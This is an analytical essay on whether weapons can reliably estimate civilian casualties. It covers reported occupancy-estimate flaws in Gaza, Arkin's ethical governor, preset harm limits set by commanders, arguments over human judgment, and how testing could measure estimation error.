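Israel's war in Gaza is a better case for judging automated casualty estimates, because the estimates there reportedly got the number of people wrong. The evidence comes mainly from anonymous Israeli officers.

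In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham described the calculation in +972 Magazine. His sources said the software started with the number of people who lived in a house before the war, then reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had supposedly left:

estimated occupants = pre-war residents × (1 − share of the neighbourhood evacuated)

If half the neighbourhood had left, the formula would count five people in a house with ten residents. But families who stay behind often crowd together. If ten houses had ten residents each and half of the 100 people left, the other 50 might gather in two houses, 25 in each, and leave eight empty. The formula's estimate of five people per house would be correct on average, but too high for the eight empty houses and far too low for the other two.

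A strike on one of the crowded houses would endanger five times as many people as estimated. Air & Space Forces Magazine says the army reportedly raised its limit for a strike on a high-level Hamas operative from one civilian casualty to 15. An estimate of five would put the strike within that limit even though the true number would be 25.

In December 2024, The New York Times reported that the army often relied on a crude model based on phone use across a wider area instead of watching the building. This model has the same averaging problem. The number of active phones can also fall because batteries die or the network fails, even if nobody has left.

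Responding to the 2024 reports, the Israeli army said that its systems are tools for analysts, that it assesses the expected advantage and collateral damage of each target individually, and that its strikes comply with the law. It hasn't published the model's estimates alongside the number of people found in the buildings. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how large the typical error was or how often analysts corrected it.

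These occupancy estimates are separate from Lavender, the better-known Israeli program that marked people as suspected militants. One intelligence source told reporters he spent 20 seconds on each target Lavender marked. Even if Lavender had identified every militant correctly, a bad occupancy estimate could have made the estimate of civilian harm far too low.

The US casualty worksheet could fail in the same way, because its average population densities can be badly wrong after people have fled or taken in relatives. Analysts can correct for this if they have watched the building, but a weapon working alone would need sensors that could count the people inside.

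### Arkin's ethical governor

The governor that Arkin, Ulam and Duncan proposed in 2009 is a detailed attempt to put such calculations inside a weapon. It works roughly as follows:

1. The robot's planning software proposes an attack. A person must already have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it.
2. The governor turns sensor readings and mission data into evidence about the target and its surroundings.
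3. It checks whether the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. If not, it blocks the attack.
4. It checks the prohibitions, such as a ban on attacking protected sites. If the attack would break any of them, it blocks the attack.
5. It checks whether any order requires force against this target. If none does, it blocks the attack, even though nothing forbids it.
6. It searches the available weapons, targeting patterns and release positions for the combination that would stop the target with the least collateral damage. If every effective combination would do too much harm for a target of that importance, it blocks the attack.
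7. If the attack is still allowed, it switches on a "permission to fire" signal.

In one simulation, a drone finds enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocks the attack because of the location. The researchers based the scenario on a 2006 case in which US forces in Afghanistan held their fire. The case is relatively easy because a map can show where the cemetery is.

The governor needs a casualty estimate at step 6. Suppose the enemy officer from the earlier examples is in a truck near some houses. The orders require at least an 80 percent chance of stopping the truck and allow no more than 3 expected civilian casualties (both numbers are invented).

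| Option | Chance of stopping the truck | Expected casualties | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small missile from the north | 60 percent | 0 | Rejected as too unlikely to work |
| Small missile from the south | 85 percent | 1 | Chosen |
| Large bomb | 95 percent | 6 | Rejected as too harmful |

This resembles the human procedure, in which planners look for a less harmful weapon before they estimate casualties. But the governor doesn't determine why attacking the truck would justify 3 casualties. If the limit were zero, the governor would block the attack, and if the required chance of success were 90 percent, no option would pass.

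The governor also needs a reliable count of civilians. In early tests, Maven's software correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, and only 30 percent in snow, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). Newer software is probably much better, but the people who matter most to a casualty estimate are smaller than tanks and may be indoors.

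### Limits that people set in advance

John Canning, an engineer at a US Navy weapons laboratory, suggested a simpler comparison, between a computed casualty estimate and the casualty threshold. That would be easy to program, but in the US procedure the threshold only determines who must approve a strike. Programming a weapon to fire whenever the estimate was below the threshold would turn a rule about who approves strikes into permission to fire.

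In *Out of the Loop* (2013), the lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argued that a weapon could be programmed to carry out something like the collateral damage methodology, because so much of it relies on data and calculation. They were more doubtful that machines would soon be able to judge military advantage, so they proposed that people set a maximum level of civilian harm for each type of target in advance, choose conservative values, and adjust them as the battle changed.

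This proposal is stronger than Canning's because the limit depends on the target. It is most plausible for short missions against a few kinds of target. Suppose commanders allow up to 5 expected casualties in an attack on an air-defence radar because it threatens aircraft due at noon. If they cancel the flight at eleven, the radar becomes a much less valuable target, but a drone that has lost its radio link would still apply the limit of 5.

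Commanders could instead choose the lowest value the radar might have during the mission, perhaps zero. The drone would then not carry out some lawful attacks, which could put friendly aircrews at risk. That is a real military disadvantage, but a more acceptable error than using a limit that has become too high.

### Who should weigh the harm?

Human Rights Watch objected in *Losing Humanity* (2012) that proportionality depends on human judgment. The legal test is what a reasonable commander would decide in the circumstances, and programmers can't foresee them all. The ICRC likewise maintains that people must make these judgments. KTVZ, an Oregon broadcaster, reports that some experts go further and say machines should never make this decision, however capable they become.

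The objection contains two claims. The first is that machines can't make the judgment well, a problem better software could eventually solve. The second is that a person should make it because a person can be responsible for the deaths. Better software doesn't address the second claim, but preset limits partly do, because a commander who writes "no more than 3" has made a judgment and can be held to it. The commander makes that judgment without seeing the street, though this matters less where fewer surprises are possible.

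Valuing the target is also difficult. Klare reports that commanders can use Maven, combined with the AI model Claude, to rank targets by strategic importance. But ranking a missile battery above a supply truck doesn't establish how many civilian casualties a strike on either would justify. To decide that, somebody has to compare military gain with human lives on a common scale, and no agreed scale exists.

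Computational models can clarify the problem without solving it. Zurek and colleagues set out the legal tests that a targeting system would need and the variables each test would use, but their system is hypothetical, and someone would still have to supply the value of the target. *Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) represents time, space and force in a single reasoning model. The AI systems in its title are the targets, not the weapons making the estimate, so the model is relevant to a strike on an enemy's AI system, where the harm might spread to civilians who depend on it.

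Whether a weapon should compute the estimate depends largely on whether the result can authorise an attack or only stop one. Arkin's governor can only block attacks that other software has proposed. If a human commander has also approved the particular strike, a mistaken block means a missed opportunity, and a mistaken pass still leaves the commander's judgment as a check. The estimate is then an additional safeguard, provided the commander doesn't become careless because of it. If nobody has reviewed the particular strike, the governor is the only check before the attack, and the objections apply in full.

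### Controlling a weapon and testing one

Someone who accepts all these objections can still use the estimate in a test, because a tester knows who is in the simulated house, can repeat the run, and hurts nobody by getting the answer wrong. A weapon has to estimate who is in a real house from what it can sense, often within seconds, and a mistake may kill the people inside.

In a test, a person sets the casualty limit, so the machine doesn't have to decide what is proportionate. If the limit is 3, a run that causes 8 casualties fails and one that causes 2 passes, but nobody has to conclude from a pass that the attack would have been lawful. The ethical objection to delegating a decision to kill doesn't apply, because a test involves no such decision.

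Testing does bring its own danger. Officials might treat a good test score as permission to let the weapon judge attacks alone, which would bring back the same objection by another route. And if a weapon does calculate estimates, even just to block attacks, the tester needs to check that calculation as well as the weapon's behaviour:

estimation error = people actually at risk − people the weapon counted

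If a weapon estimates that one of the crowded houses holds five people when it holds 25, the error is +20. With a limit of 15, the weapon would attack when it should have refused. If it estimated 25 people in a house that held five, the error would be −20, and it would refuse an attack that its limit allowed. The two errors average zero, so the tester should report them separately.

Some members of Congress want tests that could reveal such errors. Just Security reports that a bill from Senator Adam Schiff would require testing with a realistic civilian presence, while one from Senator Elissa Slotkin would require AI systems used in applying force to have error rates no higher than those of trained human operators. Slotkin's comparison would need a human baseline, such as the error in certified analysts' own counts. A weapon could have a lower average error than the analysts and still undercount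 people in the most crowded houses. The 2026 bills offer little guidance on whether a successful test should demonstrate technical accuracy, legal compliance or less harm to civilians.
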